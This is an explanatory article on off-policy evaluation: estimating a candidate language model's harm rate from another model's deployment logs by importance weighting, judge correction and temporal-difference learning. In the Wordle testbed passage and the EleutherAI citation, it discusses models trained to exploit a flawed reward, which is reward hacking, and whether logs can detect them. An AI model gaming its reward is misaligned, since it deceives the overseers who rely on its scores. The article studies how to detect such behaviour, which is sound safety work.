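# Off-policy evaluation from deployment logs: predicting a new model's harm rate before release

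## The harm rate as a quantity to estimate from another model's logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made by a different rule. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, such a rule is called a policy. Search engines, news sites and medical researchers had uses for the technique before language model developers did.

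Before every release, a model developer wants to know the new model's harm rate, which is the share of its replies, once it is in use, that a grader would label harmful. The grader may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and it can label any reply as harmful or harmless. The public has not yet used the new model, so the developer has to estimate the rate from a log of users' conversations with the deployed model. The deployed model is called the logging policy, written μ, and the new model is called the target policy, written π.

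Most safety tests before release do not measure the harm rate in deployment. They use prompts written or chosen to be difficult, and a model that fails on 5 percent of them could fail at almost any rate with ordinary users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in real traffic, per 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the rates for disallowed content ranged from 3.7 (unsafe help with self-harm) to 110.2 (sexual content). The rate for hateful content rose from 17.8 under GPT-5.2 to 39.0 under GPT-5.4, so a developer who used the old rate as a forecast would have underestimated the new one by a factor of more than two.

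### A conversation as a decision process

For example, such a log might contain a short conversation in which a user asks for help with a message to a former colleague who took credit for the user's work. The model drafts a firm, polite message. The user asks for a nastier version that brings up the colleague's divorce, and the model writes it. The user then asks for a subject line, and the model writes one. The grader labels the second reply as harassment and passes the other two.

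The *state* is everything the model is given before it replies: the developer's standing instructions, the messages so far and whatever its tools have returned. A prefix is a state as recorded in the log, ending with a user's message. The *action* is the reply. The *reward* is a number assigned to the action. Here it is 1 if the grader labels the reply harmful and 0 if not, so a high reward is bad, contrary to the usual convention. The *transition* is what happens between one reply and the next. In this example, the user reads the draft and decides what to type. The *policy* gives the probability of every possible reply in each state. The policy's *value* is its average reward.

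*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applied the same vocabulary to patients with sepsis. The state was a summary of a patient's measurements, the action was one of 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs every four hours, and the reward came only at the end, for survival or death. For language-model agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true state of the environment from the history that the agent can see. A user's intentions are part of the true state, but the model sees only the text. From here on, "state" means that visible history.

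A harm rate is then a policy value. Write hπ(s) for the probability that policy π gives a harmful reply in state s, and dπ(s) for the share of all its replies that it gives in that state over the long run, which is the policy's stationary distribution. The harm rate is

J(π) = Σ dπ(s) · hπ(s),

with the sum over all states, and multiplication by 100,000 puts it in the usual units. Rates of this form are common in the field. When Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, set the reward to 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the value of a recommendation policy became its click rate.

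### Replies and conversations

The example is a single conversation in which one of three replies is harmful, so its harm rate is one third per reply and 100% per conversation. Williams and colleagues report rates per reply. They sample user turns uniformly, so a conversation with thirty user turns enters the sample thirty times as often as a conversation with one. Their graders label only the last reply.

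No fixed factor converts the rate of harmful replies into the rate of conversations that contain one. Suppose a model gives 50 harmful replies per 100,000 replies and conversations average eight replies. Then 100,000 conversations contain 400 harmful replies. If each falls in a different conversation, 400 conversations are affected, but if they come in runs of four, only 100 are. A candidate model that prolongs conversations with harmless replies also has a lower rate per reply, even though just as many people receive harmful ones.

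The harm rate per conversation is also a policy value, but with a different reward. The first harmful reply in a conversation gets 1, every other reply gets 0, and these rewards are summed over the conversation. This reward is well defined because the state includes the earlier replies. Estimating the rate requires knowing how whole conversations with the candidate model would go, which a sample of single graded replies does not show.

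### Why the log and the release differ

Three things separate the rate in the log from the rate after release.

*Different replies in the same state.* Faced with the request for a nastier message, the candidate might leave out the divorce, or refuse.

The candidate's conversations can reach different states from those in the logs because its earlier replies differ. Its first draft might be sharp enough that the user never asks for a nastier one, or so bland that more users do.

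Conditions can also change between the logs and the release in ways that neither model caused. The release may coincide with annual reviews, when more people are angry at colleagues, or the product may have gained a tool that sends messages for the user.

With "old" for the world of the log and "new" for the world of the release, the whole difference splits exactly:

J(π, new) − J(μ, old) = Σ dμ(s) · [hπ(s) − hμ(s)] + Σ [dπ(s) − dμ(s)] · hπ(s) + [J(π, new) − J(π, old)]

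The first sum holds the states fixed and changes the replies. The second changes the states, and the last bracket changes the world. (Both sums use the old world's state shares.)

The parts can move the harm rate in opposite directions. In an invented example, 1 percent of the logged states are demands for a harsher draft, the old model gives a harmful reply to 5 percent of those, and all other states are safe. The logged harm rate is therefore 50 per 100,000 states. The candidate gives a harmful reply to only 2 percent of such demands, which lowers the rate by 30. Its blander first drafts double the share of demands to 2 percent of states, which adds 20. A seasonal change raises the share to 3 percent, which adds another 20. The released model's rate is 60, higher than the old model's, although it is at least as safe in every state. An estimate that corrected only for the replies would have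 been 20.

Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on the size of these parts. They had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from GPT-5.2's log and later, after release, prefixes from its own log. The rates on the two sets differed by at most about 2.5-fold in any category. That figure combines the second part with the third, because the later prefixes contain GPT-5.4's own earlier replies and also date from March 2026 rather than December and January. The share due to changes in the world may not be small. Misbehaviour rates moved during a single model's deployment, and the median movement was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts at the time.

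Harm rates are harder to estimate from another model's logs when users can choose among models. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) points out that whatever leads a person to pick a model can also affect how that person judges its output, so raw scores from two models' logs reflect differences between their self-selected users as well as between the models. A fixed grader that reads only the text removes the effect on judgment, but the people in the predecessor's log may still differ from those who will use the candidate. Jin and Syrgkanis's solution assumes a single round of generation, and they state that this assumption generally fails in repeated or adaptive interactions.

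### What the log must contain

The requirements for the log depend on the estimator. Reweighting weights each logged reply by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the old model. Temporal-difference (TD) learning repeatedly moves a value estimate toward the reward just seen plus the estimate for the next state. Its corrected forms adjust for the difference between dμ and dπ. In prefix replay, the candidate writes a new reply to a logged prefix and the grader labels it.

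| Estimate | Needed from the log | Needed from the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate carried forward | Labels | Nothing |
| Reweighted replies | Prefixes, replies with any hidden reasoning, token probabilities, labels | Its probability for each logged token |
| Corrected TD learning | The same in most versions, plus the order of states in each conversation | The same |
| Prefix replay | Prefixes, including instructions and tool results | New replies, which the grader then labels |
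| Labelled log with fresh replies | Prefixes, replies, labels | New replies, with or without labels |

The last row covers methods such as the one in *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026). A cheap automatic judge scores the candidate's new replies, and human labels on the old model's replies are used to correct the judge, with the most weight on the old replies closest in meaning to the new ones. The method doesn't need token probabilities, which Xiang and colleagues say are often unavailable to people who use a model through a company's interface.

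A developer can store token probabilities when the model generates them, or recompute them later by running the stored text through the old model, but recomputed probabilities can be unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recomputed them for a clone of the logging model, where every importance ratio should be 1. The effective sample size (the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision) should therefore have been 100 percent of the data, but it was 26 percent. Estimating the probabilities from the log is feasible only when there are few options. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), the action was a choice of tool and style, so two classifiers could estimate the probability of each choice. That study treated every turn separately, and its results don't cover long-run value.

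Some models produce hidden reasoning before the visible answer. This reasoning is part of the action, because the probability of the answer depends on it. Some labels also depend on it. For example, OpenAI's category "fabricated facts" covers cases where the model presents something as true after its own reasoning indicated otherwise, which a grader that sees only the answer cannot check directly.

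Tool results are harder to preserve. The log can store a search result as text, but if the candidate model issues a different search, the log has no result to give it. Some conversations also never enter the usable log. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats and anything with a file attached, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic.

### From advertising and medicine to language models

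In the classical applications, the log shows only the outcome of the action that was taken. On Yahoo's front page, a visitor saw one featured article, and nobody could know whether the same visitor would have clicked another. Li and colleagues logged visits for which the system had picked articles at random. To evaluate a new policy, they kept only the logged visits where the policy would have picked the article actually shown. With K articles to choose from, this keeps one visit in K, and those visits have the same statistics as live visits under the new policy.

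Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, asked how a system would have performed over the period of the log with a different scoring model. For five weeks, Microsoft's Bing search engine randomly varied the threshold an advertisement had to clear for a prominent position, over 22 million result pages. They reweighted those pages to predict the results of a threshold about 18 percent lower, and the predictions closely matched the results from a separate slice of traffic that used the lower threshold. The predictions assumed that users and advertisers would not react to the change, which Bottou and colleagues call an isolation assumption. In a conversation the user's reaction is the next state, so the same assumption there would assume away the second part of the mismatch.

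Results in medicine were less encouraging. Gottesman and colleagues used hospital records to evaluate sepsis treatment policies because researchers cannot test an unproven policy on patients. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, on average only 25 had received treatment that matched the new policy throughout, and the estimate depended on those few patients. One of their estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the patients whose records matched it had been less ill to begin with.

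*Lessons on off-policy methods from a notification component of a chatbot* (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2021) evaluated which of two troubleshooting cards, if any, Comcast's support assistant should show a customer. The policy chose among these three options and did not control the assistant's words. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) treated the model's responses as the actions and examined whether people's rankings of one model's responses could be used to evaluate another model. Work in 2025 and 2026 extended the idea to agents, to automatic judges and, at OpenAI, to forecasts of harm before release. Williams and colleagues cite the Bing study as a precedent for treating a change of model as an intervention on a running system.

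Standard off-policy evaluation, as Landesberg and Narayan note, assumes that nobody can run the target policy, whereas a candidate language model can generate text cheaply and the expensive step is good labelling. Bottou and colleagues had already worked out that to replay old data through a new system, an analyst must know every mechanism between the change and the measurement. In advertising, one of those mechanisms is the user's decision to click, which the analyst doesn't fully know. For a single graded reply, the developer has both mechanisms needed, the candidate and the grader, and can privately give the candidate the logged request for a nastier message and label what it writes.

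The user is absent from the private run, so we cannot learn from the log or the candidate whether this user would have asked for a nastier version after reading the candidate's first draft. Agents raise a similar problem with tools, since their actions can have irreversible side effects. Williams and colleagues observe that running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the evaluation is meant to predict. For chat, then, methods that correct for the stationary distribution have the strongest case over prefix replay in the second part of the mismatch, where the candidate's earlier replies change what users ask next.

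## Reweighting whole logged replies by importance ratios

The simplest correction keeps the logged states and changes only how much each logged reply counts. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old model to write a given reply, that reply's label counts twice.

Suppose the old model responds to the demand for a nastier message by attacking the former colleague in 5 percent of its replies, while the candidate would do so in 2 percent. A log with 1,000 such demands holds about 50 harmful replies. Each gets a weight of 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, so together they count as 20. This gives the correct estimate of 2 percent for the candidate without generating any replies from it.

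### The estimator and its proof

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each token given the prefix and the tokens before it. For the t-th token of a logged reply, the importance ratio ρₜ is the candidate's probability for that token divided by the old model's. The probability of a whole reply a in state s is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio for the whole reply is a product too:

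W = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T = π(a|s) / μ(a|s).

Let Y be 1 if the grader labelled the reply harmful and 0 if not. The estimate from n logged replies is the average of the weighted labels, (1/n) Σ Wᵢ Yᵢ. Statisticians call this importance sampling or inverse propensity scoring. The proof that it is right on average takes two lines:

E[W · Y | s] = Σₐ μ(a|s) · [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] · Y(s,a)

= Σₐ π(a|s) · Y(s,a) = hπ(s).

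The old model's probability cancels only if it is above zero for every harmful reply the candidate could write, which is called the coverage condition. When this condition fails, the sum omits the harmful replies that the old model could not write, and the estimate is too low. Language models give nearly every token some tiny probability, so coverage usually holds in theory, but it can still fail because of the sampling settings. If a product samples only from the most likely tokens at each step, all other tokens have a probability of zero. A candidate with looser settings can then write replies that could not appear in the old model's logs, however large those logs are.

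The estimate, averaged over the logged prefixes, converges to Σ dμ(s) · hπ(s). This equals the old rate plus the first part of the mismatch, which is the change in replies in the same states. To also correct for the change in states, an analyst must multiply by the ratios of all the earlier replies in the conversation or use a distribution ratio, which is a single number for each state.

### Self-normalised and clipped weights

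The plain average can produce harm rates above 100 percent. If a log of 2,000 replies contains one harmful reply with a weight of 5,000, the estimated rate is 250 percent.

The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights in place of n:

Σ Wᵢ Yᵢ / Σ Wᵢ.

The result is a weighted average of zeros and ones, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change it, so errors of that kind have no effect. But the estimate is biased, although the bias shrinks as the log grows. The bias matters most when a few replies have nearly all the weight, because the estimate is then close to the labels of those few. Since most replies are harmless, the estimated harm rate in that case is usually near zero.

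The clipped version replaces every weight above some limit c with c. Its variance is at most c·J/n, where J is the rate to be estimated. With a limit of 50, a rate of 50 per 100,000 and 200,000 logged replies, the standard error is at most about 35 per 100,000. Clipping again introduces bias. It can only reduce the weight of harmful replies, so the estimated harm rate is too low on average. The lost weight comes from harmful replies that the candidate is more than c times as likely to write as its predecessor. These replies reflect the candidate's new harmful behaviors, which a developer has the most reason to look for before a release.

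### How the variance grows with length

Effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting:

ESS = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ².

The effective sample size is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when one reply has all the weight. The average weight under the old model is exactly 1, so in a large log the effective sample size is close to n divided by the mean of W².

The mean of W² grows with every token. Suppose that at some point in a reply the old model gives each of two words a 50% chance, and the candidate gives them 55% and 45%. The ratio is then equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9, and its mean square is 1.01. If every token has a mean squared ratio of 1.01 and the tokens are independent, the mean of W² after T tokens is 1.01^T.

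| Length of reply in tokens | Mean of W² | Effective size of 200,000 logged replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 74,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 440 million | less than 1 |

At a harm rate of 50 per 100,000, the log of 200,000 replies contains about 100 harmful ones, but an effective sample of 1,400 would contain fewer than one on average. If the weights are unrelated to the labels, the standard error for 500-token replies is about 60 per 100,000, which is more than the harm rate. Grading 200,000 replies from the candidate would give a standard error of 5 per 100,000.

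Real tokens are not independent, but the growth does not require them to be. Whatever the earlier tokens were, the next token's ratio averages 1 under the old model, so its mean square is at least 1, and each further token either raises the mean of W² or leaves it unchanged. If the mean squared ratio is at least 1.01 at every step, whatever came before, the figures in the table are lower limits. Real replies also contain many tokens on which both models are nearly certain, and these add almost nothing. Weighting whole conversations is far worse, because eight replies of 500 tokens make 4,000 tokens, and at 1.01 per token the mean of W² is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

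The weights are also lopsided, which their average of 1 does not show. In the 55-to-45 example, the typical weight after 500 tokens is about 0.08, and only about 13 percent of replies have a weight above 1. A small number of replies with very large weights bring the average up to 1. Most logs will lack some of these replies and so give an estimate that is too low. A developer has only one log and will therefore probably get a low estimate, even though the estimator is correct on average over many logs.

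In a simulation, Xiang and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 from one distribution, computed exact ratios to another, and repeated this 200 times. The average ratio should be 1, but when the two distributions were far apart, it was below 0.0006 in 95 percent of the repetitions. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* reports that importance sampling also gave estimates that were too low early in a language model's training, underestimating by orders of magnitude how often the model exploited flaws in its reward. Those samples came from specially constructed openings, so the result is a reason for caution about the technique but doesn't measure its error on deployment logs.

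A better estimator cannot remove the difficulty in general. Dudík and co-authors (2016) studied decisions made in a single round and proved a lower bound on the mean squared error that any estimator can guarantee without a reliable model of the reward. Plain importance weighting already reaches that bound up to a constant factor. With a reliable reward model, importance weighting is no longer the best choice. For a harm rate, the grader can serve as the reward model if it has replies from the candidate to grade.

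### A test on 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan compared weighted logs with fresh replies. They took 4,961 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and had five systems answer all of them. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The others were a clone with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 scored the quality of every reply from 0 to 1, and they treated those scores as the truth. GPT-4.1 nano, a judge about 16 times cheaper, also scored every reply. They then compared 13 estimators in 16,250 runs, varying the sample size and the share of replies with GPT-5 scores.

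The effective sample size was 26 percent for the clone, but only 0.6 percent for the modified prompt, 0.7 percent for the larger model and 0.4 percent for the unhelpful one. In the last three cases, the 4,961 logged replies were equivalent to between 20 and 35 effective samples. Changing the system prompt therefore reduced the effective sample size about as much as switching to a model nearly six times the size.

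The main measure of success was how often an estimator ranked two systems correctly, which guessing would do half the time. Self-normalised weighting ranked them correctly 38 percent of the time. The best method that used fresh replies, scored by the cheap judge after calibration, did so 94 percent of the time.

Landesberg and Narayan expected that less variable weights would close the gap. They fitted two step functions of the judge's score to the raw weights, one rising and one falling. They then replaced the raw weights with a mixture of these two functions and a constant weight, in the proportions that minimised the variance of the estimate. Effective sample sizes rose to between 82 and 95 percent for every system except the clone. The typical error fell from 0.160 to 0.025, about as low as with fresh replies, but the ordering was right only 47 percent of the time.

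These seemingly contradictory results arise because the weights were nearly equal, as an effective sample size near 100 percent indicates. Equal weights give every system the same estimate, the average score of the logging policy. The error figures leave out the unhelpful system, and the remaining systems were of similar quality, so that average was close to each one's true score but gave almost no information about which was better. In a harm-rate forecast, the equivalent would be reporting the old model's harm rate as the new model's. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if the weights are the true ratios.

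#### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan's own explanation is a lower bound on the standard error. Let T be a set of replies typical of the candidate. Let α be the share of the candidate's replies that fall in T, β the share of the logged replies that do, and σ² the smallest variance of the label for any fixed reply in T. Then

standard error ≥ σ · α · √(1 + χ²) / √(β · n),

where χ² measures how differently the two models spread their replies within T. The proof drops everything from the variance except the label noise inside T, which leaves σ² times the mean of W² over T. The mean of W over T is α, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mean of W² over T is at least α²/β, and the factor 1 + χ² makes up the exact difference.

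To measure β, they call a reply typical of the candidate if its average surprise per token, under the candidate's probabilities, is no higher than the 90th percentile for the candidate's own replies. β, the share of logged replies that are typical, was 80 percent for the clone, 49 percent for the modified prompt, 26 percent for the unhelpful system and 19 percent for the larger model. They recommend against relying on logged data when β is below 70 percent. That threshold suits a log of about 5,000 replies when the aim is to detect quality differences of 0.02.

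The diagnostic is weaker than this suggests. With α at 0.9 and β at 0.19, the coverage term α/√β is only about 2, but the reported standard error for the larger model was inflated 24-fold, so most of the inflation must come from the mismatch within T. The modified prompt had the best coverage of the three altered systems but the worst inflation, 61-fold, so a developer who checked only the share of typical replies would have ranked the three cases wrongly. The proof also applies only to the exact weights, so it does not by itself explain why the replacement weights fail, since they have low variance and their error comes from bias.

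The bound is also uninformative for harm rates if a fixed grader always gives the same reply the same label, because σ is then zero and so is the bound. The same inequality gives a useful limit if T is instead the set of harmful replies. The standard error of exact weighting, as a fraction of the rate being estimated, is then at least about 1/√m, where m is the expected number of harmful replies in the log. With 100 harmful replies, the standard error is at least about 10 percent of the rate. If nine tenths of the candidate's harmful replies are of a kind with only four examples in the log, it is at least about 45 percent.

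Landesberg and Narayan also simulated the effect of reply length, using artificial tokens and exact ratios. When the two policies differed moderately or greatly, the share of typical replies fell from above 80 percent at 25 tokens to below 1 percent at 400, and the error of importance weighting grew 20- to 50-fold. The error with fresh replies stayed at about 0.01 at every length. For the smallest difference tested, the share of typical replies stayed above 70 percent well past 100 tokens, so weighting remains an option when the candidate is almost the same as the model that produced the logs.

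#### Auditing the judge

Fresh replies must be graded, and a cheap judge's errors can differ from model to model. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a correction from the cheap judge's scores to GPT-5's scores on the logging policy's replies. For each new system, they then checked on a small sample with both scores whether the corrected scores were right on average. They were for the clone, the modified prompt and the larger model, but for the unhelpful system they averaged 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting any absolute value in that case, although the system still ranked last. Without the correction, the 95 percent confidence intervals around the cheap judge's averages never contained the true value.

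Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 expensive labels per system for this audit. That is enough for average quality, but at a harm rate of 50 per 100,000, a random sample of 200 replies contains on average 0.1 harmful replies, so the audit would give almost no information about the judge's errors on harmful replies. They note that an average can be correct despite errors in subgroups and at the extremes of the scale.

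A doubly robust estimator combines both methods by scoring fresh replies and then using weighted logs to correct the judge. It is right on average if either the weights or the reward model is right. In this test it ordered 94.1 percent of pairs correctly, against 94.4 percent for fresh replies alone, so adding the logged replies brought no measurable improvement.

Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot separate two causes of failure in these results, inaccurate token probabilities and poor coverage. The clone's 26 percent shows that the recomputed probabilities were inaccurate. A developer that stores exact probabilities when it generates replies would avoid the inaccuracy but still have poor coverage.

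### Exact ratios in a word game

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (Roussel, 2026) removes the inaccuracy. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, plays Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to guess a secret word and learns after each one which letters were right. The model can choose only from a list of 156 words, so its probability for each guess is known exactly. Roussel logged 2,000 games and weighted each whole game by the product of its importance ratios. This weighting corrects for changes in the game's states as well as in the model's guesses, because the game's feedback follows fixed rules.

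The score to be estimated was flawed because it gave too much credit for right letters in wrong places. A policy counted as a reward hacker if it raised this score while getting worse at the true goal, solving games quickly. Seven attempts at reinforcement learning on the flawed score produced no hacker, so Roussel created hackers by training policies to imitate a scripted player that exploited the flaw.

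| Candidate | Effective sample size, as a share of the log | Self-normalised estimate | Unnormalised estimate | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | 0.64 | 0.397–0.413 | 0.395–0.413 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed score, not a hacker | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.382 |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.358 | 0.355 |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.444 | 0.492 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.415 | 0.443 |
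| Hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.194 | 0.524 |
| Hacker that solves few games | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.250 | 0.525 |

(The unnormalised estimates weight each guess by the ratios up to that point in the game.)

For the top three candidates, the estimates were off by roughly 0.01, which is good evidence that the method works when the ratios are exact and the candidate is close to the logging policy. Roussel had decided in advance to treat the estimates for the other four as unreliable because the effective sample size was below 0.05. Two of the self-normalised estimates in that group matched the actual score exactly and another was low by more than a quarter, but nobody could have used the log to tell which estimates were accurate.

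All three hackers that Roussel evaluated had an effective sample size of 0.00, so the log could not support an estimate for the candidates that most needed one. One of them solved 64.5 percent of its games, against 53.0 percent for the model it was trained from. It would have looked better than that model on a simple dashboard, even though its score for quick solving fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

The collapse itself is an unreliable warning sign, because the much better player also fell below the threshold and the worse player stayed above it. Roussel then used six diagnostics computed from the weights to compare one hacker with a benign policy whose weights had about the same variance. Four of them separated the two policies in the direction that indicates hacking. But none passed a preset test, which required a diagnostic to track the gap between flawed score and true performance more closely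 than it tracked distance from the logging policy.

A seventh measure, the share of a candidate's guesses to which the logging policy gave only its minimum probability, did better. This share was at most 0.05 for benign candidates, 0.12 for the worse player and 0.15 to 0.16 for the hackers. The pattern comes from one random seed and one kind of hack, and Roussel did not build the obvious counterexamples, such as a hacker that exploits the score with words to which the logging policy already gives high probability.

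The conditions were also much easier than they would be for a chatbot. A game has at most six decisions, while a 500-token reply has 500. The logging policy played a random word 15 percent of the time, which gave every word a probability of at least about 0.001 and kept each single ratio below roughly 1,000. Developers could not do the same with a deployed assistant, because 15 percent of its replies would be random text.

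### Weighting replies by their meaning

Token ratios don't capture the similarity between replies that mean the same thing in different words. Xiang and colleagues designed OTROPE to use this similarity. It turns each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then weights the old model's labelled replies so that their points can be moved onto the candidate's with the least total movement, a calculation known as optimal transport. The estimate is the automatic judge's average score for the candidate's replies, plus the weighted average of the judge's errors on the old model's replies.

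They tested it on human preferences, in one case with Koala-13B, an early open chatbot, as the old model and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the candidates. From 1,600 labelled Koala replies, they estimated how often people preferred each candidate's reply to one from a pool of four weak models. The true rates were 75.5 percent for GPT-4 and 60.7 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Method | Mean error for GPT-4 | Mean error for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
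|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Judge corrected with unweighted labels | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 |

The judge in this comparison combined five models with fewer than 15 billion parameters each. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, had errors of 0.153 and 0.228 when used as a judge without correction. OTROPE's advantage was less certain on a second benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the candidate. Its mean error was 0.103 against 0.125 for the doubly robust estimator, with a standard deviation of 0.077 over ten repetitions.

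The poor result for importance weighting is weak evidence about how the method would perform on a developer's own logs. Xiang and colleagues had no token probabilities, so they trained a classifier to tell the two models' replies apart and derived the ratios from its output. They therefore tested the method as an outsider would have to use it, without exact ratios.

OTROPE cannot work from a log alone because, like prefix replay, it needs fresh replies. It also needs a judge whose errors vary smoothly with meaning, so that the judge's error on an old reply is a good guide to its error on a similar new one. This assumption seems least safe for harmful content, where a single correct quantity or name can separate a dangerous reply from a harmless one nearby in embedding space. The guaranteed convergence rate also slows as the number of dimensions increases, and the experiments used 128. The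 tests involved outcomes that occur in 60 to 87 percent of cases, and performance on an event that occurs once in 2,000 replies is unknown. When labels are scarce and the goal is to estimate average quality, though, the evidence favours OTROPE over token ratios.

### Systems with few actions

Importance weighting began with systems that choose from a short list, and early work on language models kept the list short. In their 2024 work on human rankings, Bhargava and colleagues assumed a fixed set of possible responses to each query and rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to 1 over that set. Their synthetic tests used only seven responses, but seven responses can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and plain weighting of whole rankings had the largest error of all their estimators when people ranked the full set. They reduced the variance by weighting the set of responses shown and ignoring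 the order. If both models always show all seven, the importance ratio for the set is exactly 1, so the weights add no variance. This improvement requires a fixed list of responses, and open-ended text has none.

Some decisions in a language model product still have only a few options. At each turn, the system in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* chose one of four tool options (no tool, web search, running code or sending email) and either a concise or a detailed style, for eight possible actions. Each turn therefore needs two ratios, one for each choice, instead of hundreds per reply. The analysis clipped weights at 50, and at most 0.29 percent of them, or about one of the 350 logged turns, reached the limit.

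The estimates were imprecise even though the weights were moderate. The data came from seven students, who rated 280 turns. A policy of always using a tool had an estimated value of 0.304 (95 percent interval 0.001 to 0.524), and a policy of never using one had 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198), so the intervals overlap. The average also combined opposite effects on different groups of users. Compared with never using a tool, always using one raised estimated satisfaction by 0.5 standard deviations among users with high health literacy and low confidence in their own abilities, and lowered it by 1.4 among those with low literacy and high confidence. With so few users these figures are only suggestive, but a harm rate averaged over all users could obscure similar differences.

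The weights stayed moderate because every policy compared used the same underlying language model. Only the choice of tool and style changed, so the words that followed a given choice had the same distribution as in the log. A developer could use the method to predict the effect of a new rule for when an assistant searches the web or hands a conversation to a person. But a new model also changes the words. When two models both choose "no tool, concise", one can refuse and the other can give instructions for self-harm, and a ratio computed from the tool and style would be the same for both replies.

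## Why temporal-difference estimates can fail on another policy's data

Temporal-difference learning estimates how much harm is still to come from each state. It uses the estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the conversation, so each logged reply needs only its own importance ratio, not a product of ratios over the whole conversation.

The value of a state, vπ(s), is the expected number of harmful replies from that state onward if the candidate writes every reply. Analysts usually discount later replies, counting a harmful reply k steps ahead as γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The chance that a conversation ends has the same effect, so if one reply in eight is the last, γ is effectively 0.875. Averaging the values of opening messages gives the expected number of harmful replies per conversation. To get the harm rate, a developer would divide this by the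 expected number of replies per conversation, which is also a value, with a reward of 1 for every reply.

### The TD(0) update

Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, illustrate the idea with daily forecasts of a year-end stock index. If the forecast drops sharply one day, the earlier forecasts were probably too high, and the forecaster can lower predictions for similar situations without waiting for the year to end.

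A log contains too many states for each to have its own estimate, so the estimates have to share parameters. In the linear case, each state s has a short list of numerical features φ(s), such as the number of messages so far or whether the user has asked for something harsher. The estimate is the weighted sum θᵀφ(s), and the method learns the weights θ.

The simplest version, TD(0), goes through the log one reply at a time. In state s the old model wrote a reply, the grader gave it a reward R of 0 or 1, and the user's next message led to state s′. The update is

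θ ← θ + α · ρ · δ · φ(s), where δ = R + γ · θᵀφ(s′) − θᵀφ(s).

Suppose the current estimates are 0.02 future harmful replies when the user asks for help with a message to a colleague, and 0.10 when the user later demands a nastier version. The logged first draft was harmless, so with γ at 0.9, the TD error δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.07, and the first estimate looks too low. The step size α, say 0.1, limits the correction. If the candidate is half as likely as the old model to write that draft, ρ is 0.5, and the weights move by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.0035 times the features of the first state. This also changes the estimates for all other states that share those features.

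Multiplying by ρ makes the average update in a state equal to the one the candidate's own replies would have produced, by the same cancellation as in importance sampling. In the earlier example of eight 500-token replies, using one ratio per reply cuts the mean squared weight from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 145. Treating each token as a step would reduce the mean square further, to 1.01, but the conversation would then be 4,000 steps long, which makes TD learning less stable.

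Some methods use rewards from several steps ahead without importance ratios. Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections*, instead adjust each reward by the current value estimates. Their convergence proof applies only when each state-action pair has its own estimate, and it requires λε < (1 − γ)/γ. Here λ sets how far ahead the method looks, from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, summed over actions. If the models have almost no replies in common in some state, ε is close to 2. At γ = 0.875, λ must then stay below about 0.07, which makes the method close to TD(0).

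### The fixed point and the log's state shares

The ratio corrects for the candidate's different replies, but the updates still take place in the states that the old model's conversations reached. Averaged over a long log, they cancel out when

Aθ = b, with A = Φᵀ D (I − γPπ) Φ and b = Φᵀ D r.

- Φ is a table with one row of features per state, so Φθ lists the estimates for all states. Φᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged.
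- D has each state's share of the updates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a log, these shares are dμ(s).
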